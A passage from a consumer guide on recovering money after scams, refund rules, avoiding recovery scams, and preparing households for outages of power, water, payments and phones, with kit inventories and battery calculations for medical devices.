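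Deleting recordings may still deter a criminal who picks victims by searching social media, though nobody seems to have measured this benefit. A teacher with years of lessons online, or a grandmother who enjoys posting videos, would give up a lot for a doubtful gain. Making family accounts private takes a few minutes and does more, because it also hides relatives' names and travel plans, which an impostor needs to tell a convincing story. Switching to the phone company's standard voicemail greeting is also free.

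The more urgent job is to find out whether a bank accepts the customer's voice as a password. In 2023 a Vice reporter got into his own Lloyds Bank account with an AI copy of his voice. Customers who have enrolled in voice identification can ask the bank to turn it off and use another check.

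## After a loss: getting money back and preventing a second scam

After a criminal takes their money, victims can still affect how much they get back and whether they lose more. The chance of stopping a payment shrinks within minutes, and the risk of a second scam can last for years.

### The first hour, day and month

The steps below are in order of urgency. The order draws on the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, which describes how the bureau gets stolen transfers frozen, and on guidance from FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit. Nobody has tested the full sequence.

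In the first hour:

1. Stop answering the scammer, but don't delete any messages. If he has had remote control of a computer, disconnect it and use another device.
2. Ring the bank's fraud line on the number on the card. Ask it to recall the payment, alert the receiving bank and block anything still waiting to go out. For a card payment, ask about a chargeback, which reverses it through the card network. For gift cards or cryptocurrency, contact the card issuer or the exchange as well.
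3. Report the crime online, through IC3 in the US, ReportCyber in Australia, or Report Fraud (the successor to Action Fraud) in most of the UK. American victims should also ask their bank for a "hold harmless" letter, which protects the receiving bank if it sends the money back.

On the same day:

4. Save screenshots of messages, profiles, adverts and receipts, and write down what happened while it is fresh.
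5. Secure the email account first, then the bank accounts. Freeze credit if the scammer has identity documents.
6. Tell someone trustworthy, who can make calls and watch for the next approach.

In the first month:

7. Claim a refund in writing. If the bank refuses, ask for its reasons and complain to the ombudsman, where the country has one. In the UK and Australia this is free.
8. Check statements and credit files for anything new, and be suspicious of anyone who offers to recover the money.

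For a transfer abroad, FinCEN needs the names and numbers of both accounts, both banks and their countries, the date, the currency and amount, and a summary of the fraud. Victims send these details to the police or the FBI, not to FinCEN.

Reporting a scam to the police as well as the bank can help recover the money. In August 2025, American home buyers wired more than $449,000 after receiving an email from someone impersonating their attorneys. They told their bank, and the attorneys tried but failed to reach the receiving bank. After the buyers filed a complaint with the FBI, its recovery team asked the receiving bank to freeze the account, which still held the full amount.

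### How quickly the money moves

Scammers usually have victims pay into a mule's account, then move the money on. Researchers at RUSI, a British think tank, studied Lloyds Banking Group's data on known mule accounts in the summer of 2024. Just under 28% of the money left within 15 minutes and another 25% within an hour, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Over half of fraud payments in money mule account*. Less than 15% stayed for more than a day. A bank that froze the account after an hour could have caught a little under half of the money, though banks can sometimes trace the rest to the next account.

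The FBI's recovery team has a much better record than those figures might suggest. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 cases, or 58%. But it acts only in cases that meet its criteria, which made up about 0.4% of all complaints and involved nearly $300,000 on average. In the 642 cases involving people aged 60 and over, it froze about half of the money.

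Recovery figures from elsewhere depend heavily on which cases are counted. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a consultancy's study for the UK regulator, measured how much banks recovered from scams that qualified for a refund. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Quarterly Scam Losses by Typology from 2023 to 2025* (2025) gives the amount police recovered in half a year, and Scam.sg's *Mid-Year Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2025* gives the losses for the same period.

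| Cases counted | What happened to the money | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3,900 cases taken up by the FBI team, 2025 | Frozen | 58% |
| UK scams that qualified for a refund, after October 2024 | Recovered by the victim's bank | 16% |
| All scam losses reported in Singapore, first half of 2025 | Recovered by police | 12% |

Frozen money doesn't always reach the victim. Since 2015, FinCEN's programme for transfers abroad has helped stop $1.8 billion and return just over $1 billion.

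None of these figures shows how recovery declines with each hour of delay. FinCEN says it has the best chance of recovering money when victims report a transfer within 72 hours. An American banker quoted by ABA Banking Journal (2024) also described a 72-hour window and said it was shrinking. In the Australian Federal Police's *AFP saves mum and dad business from cyber criminals*, a police commander said that victims who recovered money had usually reported within 24 hours. A late report is still worth making. An Australian home buyer reported a fraud of more than $800,000 after two days, and police recovered $777,000, according to Information Age's *How police recovered $777,000 from business email scam*.

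PYMNTS's *53% of Scam Victims Recover Money When They Tell Their Bank* describes an American survey in which 53% of victims who told their bank got back most or all of their money, compared with 12% of those who told nobody. People may be more likely to report losses they expect to recover, which could explain part of that gap. The survey also included people whose account details criminals had used, and banks often have to refund those losses.

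### Who bears the loss

If the money is gone, the victim can only hope that a bank will refund it from its own funds. The law usually requires this for unauthorised fraud, because the bank paid out without the customer's order. In an authorised payment scam, however, the bank carried out a genuine instruction, and the payment passed the normal security checks. Banks also argue that guaranteed refunds would encourage carelessness and false claims.

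The case for refunds is that a customer can't tell that an account belongs to a money mule, while the bank holding it can see money arrive and leave within minutes. A bank that has to refund victims also has more reason to prevent scams.

The main rules in late 2026 are as follows, leaving out many exceptions.

| Place | If the criminal made the payment | If the victim made the payment |
|---|---|---|
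| UK | The bank normally refunds it, and the customer may bear up to £35 | Banks must refund most domestic transfers by consumers, up to £85,000 |
| US | For most electronic transfers, the customer bears up to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card or login within two business days, and more after that | No general federal right to a refund |
| EU | The bank normally refunds it, and the customer may bear up to €50 | No general right to a refund; negotiators agreed in November 2025 to cover scammers who pose as the customer's own bank, but only after a transition period |
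| Australia | Under a code most banks have signed, the bank bears most losses unless the customer contributed to them | No automatic refund; a 2025 law allows compensation from a business that broke its anti-scam duties, once those duties apply to it |

Ireland shows what the gap means for households in the EU. Authorised payment scams now make up more than 45% of payment fraud there by value, up from 35% in 2024, according to The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*. The losses came to €74.8 million. On 4 December 2026, the Central Bank of Ireland said firms must do more to stop victims being left out of pocket.

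Getting money back depends heavily on who made the payment, so victims should describe exactly what happened. A woman who only read out a login code shouldn't agree that she "authorised" the transfer the caller then made.

### The British refund rule

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund people who were tricked into making a bank transfer. The victim's bank should pay within five business days, and the bank that received the money covers half the cost. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100. It can refuse customers who weren't cautious enough, for example because they ignored a specific warning or were slow to report the scam. It can't make the deduction or apply the caution test if a customer's vulnerability made it much harder for them to protect themselves.

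The rule doesn't cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or transfers between a person's own accounts, unless a scammer controlled the receiving account. Many investment scams therefore fall outside it.

Frontier Economics compared the rule's first year with April to December 2023, before banks had started preparing for it. The value of scams, counted by the date the victim paid, fell by about 21%, equivalent to £73 million a year. Banks refunded 65% of all losses, up from 54%.

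The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. Frontier therefore checked whether fraud fell most where the rule gave firms the strongest new incentive. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut it by 23% at most, and some didn't cut it at all. Managers also told Frontier that they had invested in fraud controls because they might have to pay refunds.

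This is good evidence that the rule helped, but not that it caused the whole 21% fall. Firms with unusually high fraud in one year tend to have less the next, even if nothing else changes. More banks also introduced name checks during the same period. But Frontier thinks fraud would probably have grown without the rule, partly because of AI, in which case the benefit was larger than £73 million.

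Late reporting is a bigger problem. Frontier collected its data in December 2025 and counted only scams that victims reported within six months, so that both periods were comparable. In 2023, scams reported within six months made up about 80% of the value that victims eventually reported. The limit excludes many investment scams. In 594 cases handled by Refundee, a firm that represents fraud victims, victims took as long as 18 months on average to report them. Nobody yet knows whether the rule reduced scams that take longer to report.

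UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, objects that this makes the evaluation incomplete. Its figures show that authorised payment scams rose by 19% in 2025. Both findings can be true because UK Finance counts a scam when a bank closes the claim, and many claims closed in 2025 were for payments made before the rule began. UK Finance also includes business and international payments. When Frontier counted by claim date and left out investment scams, its trend broadly matched UK Finance's.

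Losses rose by another 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, and cases rose by 25%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Late reporting may explain part of the rise in losses, because investment scams, which victims may report late, made up 40% of losses. It probably explains less of the rise in cases, because 69% of cases were purchase scams, which buyers usually notice when the goods don't arrive. Frontier had already found an increase in small scams in the spring and summer of 2025, so part of the first-year improvement may not have lasted.

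Some criminals may also have switched to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses from international scams against individuals rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule.

Firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million by Frontier's estimate. If the rule caused the whole increase in international scams, and also reduced the scams that victims report late, that estimate falls to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain.

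### Why 65% and 88% are both right

The Payment Systems Regulator says that victims got back 88% of the money they claimed, excluding claims that the banks judged ineligible. Frontier's figure of 65% is a share of nearly all the scam losses that banks confirmed, including many that the rule doesn't cover.

Suppose victims report losses of £100, and their banks decide that £74 qualifies. If the banks refund £65, they have returned 88% of the qualifying losses and 65% of the total. This is only an illustration, because the real figures come from different sets of data. The 65% is the better guide for someone who doesn't yet know whether a claim will qualify.

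Neither figure includes people who never claim. In a survey the regulator published in October 2025, 49% of victims had not tried to get their money back, and 71% didn't know about the policy.

The chance of a refund also depends on the bank. After the rule began, individual firms refunded between 21% and 94% of losses. Differences in record-keeping explain some of that range, and some firms' customers lose more money in ways the rule doesn't cover. But banks also judge claims differently. One refused more than a quarter of claims because the customer hadn't been cautious enough, while others never gave that reason. Firms classed customers as vulnerable in 2% to 38% of claims. A refusal may therefore be worth challenging, especially if the victim was ill, bereaved or otherwise vulnerable at the time.

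Victims of slow scams may run out of time before they know they have a claim, because banks don't have to refund scams that customers report more than 13 months later. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) lists this limit as an issue to discuss with industry and consumer groups, and the regulator plans to announce its decisions in May 2027.

### Do refunds make people careless?

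Frontier found no evidence that British customers had become less careful. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer hadn't been cautious enough, and 0.5% because they confirmed that the customer was lying about being scammed. In the first quarter of 2026, banks rejected 2% of claims for lack of caution, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026).

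Low rejection rates are weak evidence that people stayed careful. Banks told Frontier that it was hard to reject a claim for carelessness even when they suspected it, and a few thought false claims had increased. Nobody directly measured how carefully people paid before and after the change.

Behaviour might also have stayed the same simply because few consumers knew that the policy existed (only 24% in January 2025). People won't become less careful because of a refund they don't know about, so the first year is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone knew. Even then, a customer who took less care would risk having their claim refused, and would still have to go through the scam.

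### Why one loss often leads to another

US postal inspectors seized the customer databases of four mail-fraud businesses that had sold fake lottery prizes and psychic readings between 1999 and 2018. The records covered nearly 1.4 million victims and 11.9 million payments, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025). Researchers could count the payments instead of relying on victims to remember and admit their losses.

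In *Using scammers' data to estimate the impact*, Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2025) found that 62% of the victims had responded more than once. The 8.8% who had responded more than 20 times lost an average of $1,771 each, and their losses made up 62% of the money the scammers took.

Individual payments were small, around $23 for fake prizes, and the heaviest losses came from paying often. On average, 201 days passed between a person's first and second payments, but among people who had paid more than 20 times, the later gaps shrank to about 20 days. A relative who looks only for one large withdrawal could miss these repeated small payments.

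Victims in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again than those in their 50s. They may have received more letters, but the databases can't show this because they recorded only successful approaches. The 62% figure applies only to these four businesses, not to fraud in general. It could be too low even for their victims, because the records don't show payments to other scammers.

The postal trial suggests that repeated, tactful warnings can prevent some further payments. The best time to give them is probably in the months after a first loss, because the long first gap gives families time to act. If the victim agrees, a family can also check small regular payments and cheque stubs each month.

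### Offers to recover the money

In a recovery scam, criminals offer to retrieve money the victim has already lost. According to AARP, they buy and sell lists of recent victims and pose as consumer advocates or government agents. They may describe the first fraud in detail, which makes them seem official, and then ask for an advance fee or bank details. Some send a fake cheque for too much money and try to get the victim to return the difference before the bank detects the fake.

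Paying an openly commercial recovery firm is risky too. The Australian government's National Anti-Scam Centre warns in *Criminals targeting victims of previous scams promising financial recovery* that such firms are hard to tell from scammers and often charge large fees for steps that victims could take for free. Investigators can sometimes trace the money, but victims almost never get it back this way, so a screenshot of stolen cryptocurrency in an account is no reason to pay a fee.

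Families can make it a rule never to pay anyone in advance to get stolen money back, and never to deal with anyone who contacts them first and promises to recover it. But real investigators sometimes call victims. In 2025, the FBI's Operation Level Up notified 3,780 people that they were caught up in a cryptocurrency investment scam. Someone who gets such a call can check it by hanging up and calling the agency at a number they look up themselves.

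### When the victim still believes the scammer

In 2025, 78% of the people Operation Level Up contacted didn't know they were being scammed. UK Finance says romance scam victims make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise. By then the scammer may have warned the victim that relatives will be jealous or that banks always obstruct good investments.

No trial seems to have tested how to persuade someone in this position. British banks told Frontier that specialist staff often have to talk to customers directly to "break the spell". The FBI describes victims who stopped after its agents called, including one about to cash in $750,000 of retirement savings and another about to sell her house to invest $500,000. These are selected successes, but they suggest that an outsider with authority can sometimes help when family can't.

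The family will probably do better asking the man to pause his payments than asking him to admit he was scammed. He can agree to "Will you wait until Thursday and talk to the bank's fraud team with me before you send any more?" without accepting that his girlfriend isn't real. If he agrees, a temporary account lock can help him keep to it. Relatives can also warn his bank, which may refuse to discuss his account but can still look into the payments. Questions he can check for himself, such as whether he has ever been able to withdraw the whole balance, may persuade him more than a list of proofs, which he could forward to the scammer to rebut.

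Learning that they were scammed can put victims in danger. The FBI referred 38 of the people it notified in 2025, about one in 100, to a specialist for suicide intervention. In a British survey that Frontier cites, 85% of victims reported long-term effects. A refund doesn't undo the shame, or the grief of victims who loved someone who never existed.

Relatives should therefore plan to stay with the person after breaking the news, and wait until another day to discuss how it happened. If the victim talks about suicide, they should get help before ringing the bank. They can call or text 988 in the US, or ring Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland. If the danger is immediate, they should call the emergency services.

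## Getting through outages of power, water, payments and phones

A household can't stop someone from hacking the local waterworks the way it can hang up on a scammer, so it can only prepare to manage without water for a while. Past outages, few of which involved AI, are the best guide to how long an outage might last and what people miss most.

### Have AI-assisted attacks cut off a household service?

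Between 26 and 28 July 2026, attackers tampered with the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves in American water systems. In Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, they shut down the controls of the well and the treatment plant. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that this left the town with only the water in its tower. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the city asked people to use less, and that workers had the water flowing again within a couple of hours by running the pump manually. The attackers hit more than 30 systems in Minnesota, but most customers probably noticed nothing. Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, kept its supply going throughout.

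The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the tampering had caused flooding and loss of water pressure elsewhere, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which counted at least seven affected states. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* later raised the count. In Clayton County, outside Atlanta, officials briefly told residents to boil their water.

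It isn't clear whether AI played any part in the water attacks. Many of the devices were open to the internet, and some still had their factory passwords, so breaking in took little skill. But that August, five US agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) that attackers were using AI to write scripts against a common make of industrial controller. The agencies thought the attackers were probably exploring the systems and preparing for later disruption, and didn't name any service that the scripts had cut off. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reports that the targeted device had played a key role in the water attacks, so a connection is possible. AI now saves attackers much of the effort of studying manuals or getting hold of the equipment to learn how it works.

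Skinner reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in early December it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on infrastructure operators. Geller (2026) reports in *U.S. energy utilities in crosshairs of Iran-linked hackers* that the security company Palo Alto Networks described a new campaign against US energy utilities by an Iran-linked group. In late November a news report blamed a cyberattack for blackouts in several Israeli cities, but Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) treats the cause as unconfirmed.

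Cyberattacks have interrupted household water, mostly for hours, and attackers who target such systems now use AI, but there seems to be no confirmed case of an AI-assisted attack cutting off household water. Attackers can also cut power without AI, as they did in December 2015, when about 225,000 Ukrainian customers lost electricity for several hours.

To a household, an ordinary fault can look the same as an attack. In July 2025 a computer problem led to a boil-water notice in three Minneapolis suburbs, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Perfect storm’ led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory* (2025). Schools and businesses closed, and one resident who found no pressure at his tap thought his plumbing had failed. In November 2026, Americans went through a daylong Microsoft outage, bank failures that affected transactions, and a nationwide halt to flights. Officials found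 no evidence of malice behind these failures, according to Skinner's *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (2026).

### What earlier outages were like

| Outage | What stopped | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Power, then many phones and card payments | Less than a day |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and shops | Hours to several days |
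| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Insurance processing at many US pharmacies | About two weeks for most pharmacy services |
| Texas, February 2021 | Power and running water | On average, 42 hours without power and 52 without water, among those who lost them |

The Iberian blackout began at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. European grid operators traced it to a rise in voltage that tripped one power plant after another, and found no cyberattack. Most people had power again by that night and nearly everyone by the next morning. Phones failed more gradually, because many masts have batteries that last a few hours. People who relied on their phones for news, payments and directions lost all three that afternoon. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, measured a fall of about 90% in Portugal's traffic and 80% in Spain's within five hours.

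A power cut can also stop the water supply, especially in tall buildings that need pumps. According to Mukhina (2026), in *One of largest Russian attacks yet on Ukraine’s energy system*, Russian strikes on the energy system in November 2026 caused blackouts and left Kyiv without water. A household that loses electricity should fill a few containers while the taps still run.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, though the power stayed on. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Tully and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruption at 759 of the roughly 2,200 US hospitals they could monitor. For most households the problem was a cancelled flight, a postponed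 appointment or a card that didn't work, and stored food didn't help with any of these.

The February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare is the closest model for a cyberattack that harms people without affecting the power grid. The company passes insurance claims between pharmacies, doctors and insurers. Criminals used stolen login details to enter through a remote-access page that had no second login check, then locked the company's systems. Many pharmacists couldn't check what a patient's insurance covered, so some patients had to pay the full price, wait or leave without their medicine. The company restored electronic prescribing about two weeks later. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported an effect on patient care. The association was asking for financial help for its members, and the survey didn't measure how many patients became ill.

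In a smaller case in October 2026, a suspected cyber incident stopped bill payments through CUSI, whose systems serve utilities in several states, and some customers paid by cash or cheque (Topping, 2026, *Suspected cyber incident at CUSI disrupts utility bill payments*). Anyone who pays this way should keep the receipt.

### What hurts people when the power fails

In August 2003, a blackout hit New York City in warm weather. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared deaths on the two days of the blackout with the number expected from the season, the temperature and the usual pattern, and estimated about 90 extra deaths. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and deaths from disease by only 25%, but most of the extra deaths were from disease because accidents normally cause a small share of deaths. These disease deaths are easy to miss because a doctor who certifies a heart attack may have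 no reason to mention the blackout.

During the winter storm of February 2021, the Texas grid operator ordered power cuts to prevent a wider collapse, and millions of homes lost electricity in freezing weather. The state health department later counted 246 deaths linked to the storm.

| Cause of death, Texas 2021 | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to cold | 161 | 65% |
| An existing illness that got worse | 25 | 10% |
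| Road accidents | 22 | 9% |
| Carbon monoxide | 19 | 8% |
| Fire | 10 | 4% |
| Falls | 9 | 4% |

These people died because of the storm, and not all of them had lost power. The count may be too low. BuzzFeed News estimated that about 700 more people than usual died in the state, with a range of 426 to 978.

Heat could be even more dangerous in a hot city. *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Stone et al., 2023) modelled a long blackout during a severe heat wave in Phoenix, Arizona, and estimated nearly 13,000 deaths. That was a simulation of an extreme case, but similar deaths have occurred on a smaller scale. In 2017, 12 residents of a Florida nursing home died after Hurricane Irma cut the power to its air conditioning.

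Generators, charcoal grills and camping stoves, which people often use during power outages, give off carbon monoxide, a gas that has no smell and can kill. Iqbal and colleagues (2012), in *A Review of Disaster-Related Carbon Monoxide Poisoning*, collected 1,888 US cases from 1991 to 2009, 75 of them fatal. Generators were the main source in 83% of the deaths, and in two-thirds of those generator deaths the machine was indoors. Opening a window or garage door doesn't make it safe to run a generator indoors. US safety officials advise running it outdoors, at least 20 feet (about six metres) from the house, with the exhaust pointing away from the house.

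Power cuts can also stop medical equipment. Prezant and colleagues found that failed breathing devices accounted for much of the extra demand on New York's emergency services during the 2003 blackout. During the Iberian blackout, three members of a family in Galicia died of carbon monoxide poisoning, reportedly after starting a generator to run a breathing machine for one of them.

Missed medicines matter more the longer an outage lasts. Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households for *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018). About 14% reported trouble getting medicines after the 2017 storm, and nearly 10% reported trouble with breathing equipment that needed electricity. The average household went 84 days without power that year, so these figures are a poor guide to a weekend outage.

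Hunger was not a leading cause of death in any of these events. Before planning two weeks of meals, a household with limited time should work out how to stay warm or cool, power any medical device and keep taking its medicines.

### Do household kits reduce harm?

Governments have recommended emergency kits for decades with very little research on what they achieve. Heagele's (2016) literature review, *Lack of Evidence Supporting the Effectiveness of Disaster Supply Kits*, found no good evidence that people with kits fared better in disasters. No later trial seems to have given kits to some households and compared their injuries, illness or recovery after an outage with those of households without kits.

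Most studies count households' supplies. In *Household Preparedness for Public Health Emergencies* (2012), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported on surveys in 14 states. About 95% of households had a working torch and 83% had three days of food, but only 54% had three days of water. Officials can use these figures to decide which item to promote, but the figures don't show whether families with water were healthier after a storm.

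*Improving Latino Disaster Preparedness Using Social Networks* (Eisenman et al., 2009) describes a trial of two ways to get people to prepare. Researchers randomly assigned people in Los Angeles to small discussion groups or mailed information. People in both conditions stocked more supplies, and those in the discussion groups improved more. This is decent evidence about how to persuade people to prepare, but the trial measured what they owned, not how well they managed in an outage.

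Comparing prepared and unprepared households after a disaster wouldn't show whether preparing helped, because people with stored supplies often also have more money, better insulated homes and a car, all of which help in an outage. A trial would avoid that problem, but it would have to wait for an outage that nobody can predict.

The evidence for carbon monoxide alarms is somewhat better. *Use of Carbon Monoxide Alarms to Prevent Poisonings During a Power Outage* (2004) examined 124 poisonings after an ice storm cut off power around Charlotte, North Carolina, in December 2002. It reported that 96% of the severe cases were in homes without a working alarm. The study didn't establish how many unharmed homes also lacked one, which limits what the figure shows. Still, an alarm detects a gas that people can't, and it can wake them while there is time to get out.

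The case for an emergency kit is as simple as the case for a torch in a power cut. But nobody knows how often a kit makes an outage merely inconvenient instead of harmful, so there is no good reason to buy an expensive one.

### Three days, a week or longer

Official targets vary because governments make different assumptions about when help will arrive.

| Who gives the advice | How long to prepare for | Reasoning |
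|---|---|---|
| European Union | At least 72 hours | The first days of a severe disruption are the most critical |
| Sweden | A week | Officials can first help the people who need it most, including in wartime |
| Germany | Ten days, though a smaller supply also helps | Help may be slow to arrive in a major disaster |
| US CDC, for water | At least three days, and two weeks if possible | Supplies may be cut off or unsafe for some time |

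These are planning judgements, and none seems to come from a study of how much harm each extra day of supplies prevents. Three days' supplies would have easily covered the Iberian blackout and the average household's outage in Texas. They would have been far too little in Asheville, North Carolina, where residents waited 53 days for safe tap water after Hurricane Helene wrecked the water system in 2024. A household can't sensibly store that much water, so in a disaster of that size it needs deliveries or somewhere else to stay.

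Three days of supplies is a reasonable first target. A week's worth makes more sense for people who live far from shops, depend on medicines or would struggle to collect more. Help from neighbours can make either amount last longer.

The Dutch central bank suggests keeping €70 in cash per adult and €30 per child to cover 72 hours. The European Central Bank's *Keep Calm and Carry Cash* (2025) says Dutch, Austrian and Finnish authorities suggest around €70 to €100 per person, or enough for three days of essentials. Sweden recommends enough for a week, in small denominations, along with more than one kind of payment card. Small notes matter because a shop without a working till may not have change. Keeping more than this is hard to justify, since cash can burn or get stolen, and scammers send couriers to collect it from people's doors.

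### An inventory for two adults and two children

The water figures below assume three litres per person a day for drinking and simple cooking. The three-day cash figure follows the Dutch advice, and the seven-day figure uses the same daily rate.

| Item | Three days | Seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | 36 litres (18 two-litre bottles) | 84 litres (42 bottles) |
| Food, at about 8,000 calories a day | 24,000 calories | 56,000 calories |
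| Prescription medicines | At least a week's supply | At least a week's supply, with a margin |
| Cash in small notes | €200 | About €470 |
| Light | A torch for each person and spare batteries | The same, with more batteries |
| News | Battery or wind-up radio | The same |
| Phones | One 20,000 mAh power bank | Two, or one and a car charger |
| Warmth | A sleeping bag or two blankets each | The same |
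| Safety | Battery carbon monoxide alarm and first-aid kit | The same |

The food should be what the family already eats. A kilo of oats, 1.5 kg of crackers, a 700 g jar of peanut butter, 12 tins of beans, six tins of fish, 600 g of nuts and dried fruit and three litres of long-life milk come to roughly 24,000 calories. None of this needs cooking. A tin opener is essential, and a baby needs formula and extra water to mix it.

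Three litres doesn't cover washing or flushing a toilet. British advice gives ten litres per person a day as a more comfortable amount, which would be 120 litres for this family over three days, more than most flats have room for. A bath filled at the first warning can provide water for flushing as long as the drains still work, though it is a drowning risk for a small child left alone near it.

People should eat the food in the fridge first. It keeps for about four hours after the power fails if the door stays shut, while a full freezer stays cold enough for about 48 hours. Most insulin remains usable for up to 28 days at ordinary room temperature, so people don't need to throw it away or skip a dose because the fridge has stopped working. They should check the leaflet for their own product before an outage, while they can still phone the pharmacist.

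Someone who normally collects a prescription on the last day can ask to collect it a week earlier from now on, and always use the oldest box first. This provides a week's reserve of medicine without a special purchase. Insurers or rules on controlled drugs may prevent this, but the doctor or pharmacist can say what is allowed. A paper list of medicines and doses helps if the pharmacy's computer is down.

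### A battery for a medical device

Suppose one of the adults sleeps with a breathing machine that draws 40 watts for eight hours a night. The energy it needs is the power multiplied by the time:

40 watts × 8 hours = 320 watt-hours

A battery has to hold more than the 320 watt-hours the machine uses in a night. If converting the current for a wall plug loses 15% of the battery's energy, the battery must hold 320 ÷ 0.85, or about 376 watt-hours. Leaving a fifth of the charge in reserve, for a cold night or an ageing battery, raises that to about 470. A 500 watt-hour portable power station should therefore last one night, and three nights without recharging would take about 1,400 watt-hours.

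An ordinary 20,000 mAh power bank stores only about 74 watt-hours, because its capacity is rated at the 3.7 volts of its cells. Even with a suitable outlet, it could run the machine for less than two hours. A car's 12-volt socket can recharge the larger battery at about 100 watts, so replacing the energy used each night would take four or five hours. Like a generator, the car has to be outdoors while its engine runs.

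The label on a machine often shows its maximum power, so a cheap plug-in meter gives a better measure of what it actually uses. Many sleep apnoea machines use much less power with the heated humidifier off, and some have a 12-volt lead that reduces the energy lost in converting the battery's power. The owner should ask the supplier about both, then test the battery by running the machine on it for one ordinary night.

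Some equipment needs far more energy. An oxygen concentrator that runs constantly at 300 watts uses 7,200 watt-hours in a day, more than 14 of those 500 watt-hour batteries can hold. For someone who depends on one, the realistic plan is usually backup oxygen cylinders and an agreed place to go. Power companies in many countries keep a register of customers with medical needs. Registered customers may get earlier warnings or extra help, but registration doesn't guarantee that their power will stay on.

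### Cheaper versions

Much of the list costs nothing. Washed soft-drink bottles hold tap water as well as purpose-made containers, though milk cartons are too hard to clean. Blankets can come from the beds, and writing the paper lists takes ten minutes. A family that adds one tin to its weekly shop will have a dozen in three months, and one that sets aside €5 a week will have €200 in 40 weeks. If money is very short, any medicine somebody can't safely miss should come first, then a torch and a carbon monoxide alarm, and then the cash.

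Renters can do nearly all of this without the landlord's permission. A battery alarm can stand on a shelf. Water weighs a kilogram per litre, so 36 litres should be spread along a cupboard floor or under the beds rather than loaded onto one shelf. In a cold flat, a family can shut off all but one room and sleep there together. A barbecue or camping stove is never safe in that room, however cold it gets.

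A large battery is the hardest item to afford. Before buying one, patients should ask the equipment supplier, the health service and the power company whether they lend or subsidise batteries. Pacific Gas and Electric, for example, has given batteries to some Californian customers who rely on medical equipment.

### How household plans fail

The most common problem is that emergency supplies get old, especially in a sealed box that nobody opens. Keeping food on the ordinary shelves avoids this, because it gets eaten and replaced. For everything else, a family can set two dates a year to change the tap water in the bottles, test the torches and alarm, recharge the batteries and check whether the children have outgrown anything.

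A generator needs more thought than any other purchase. Besides the risk of carbon monoxide poisoning, it needs safely stored fuel, and it can electrocute repair workers if the owner plugs it into the house wiring without a transfer switch. A household that only wants to charge phones and run a 40-watt device is much better off with a battery, which gives off no carbon monoxide. Torches are better than candles, which can start a fire that is harder to deal with in the dark when the phones are down.

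Many plans also depend on the internet in ways people don't notice. *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Kyiv residents used their electricity distributor's website to plan around long power cuts until hackers knocked it offline in December 2026. A family's plan can fail in the same way if its phone numbers, insurance details and map to a relative's home are stored only in the cloud. Home phone lines that run over broadband also usually stop working in a power cut, unless the router has a backup battery.

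Families should keep phone numbers, medical details and a meeting place on paper, and decide who will collect the children if nobody can ring. They can test the plan by switching off the wifi, mobile data and lights for one evening, while leaving the heating and any medical equipment on. If somebody needs a phone to find information, such as where the torches are, the family should add it to the plan.

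## What neighbours and local institutions can do

Even a well-prepared household may need someone else to notice that it is in trouble, such as a neighbour who knocks during a long power cut or a bank clerk who asks a scam victim what the cash is for. Disaster researchers say that social capital, the ties and trust that let people get help from one another, saves lives and speeds recovery. They have some evidence for this, but not enough to support so strong a claim.

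### Do social ties save lives?

Much of the evidence comes from the tsunami of 11 March 2011, which killed more than 18,000 people in northeastern Japan. Residents had roughly 40 minutes to an hour after the earthquake to reach high ground, and many older people couldn't manage it alone. In some towns nobody died, while others lost a tenth of their population. *The physical and social determinants of mortality in the 3.11 tsunami* (Aldrich and Sawada, 2015) compared 133 municipalities and found that wave height, social capital and support for the long-ruling party all influenced death rates. It measured social capital by the local crime rate, treating low crime as a sign of strong ties, although low crime could also reflect many other things about a town.

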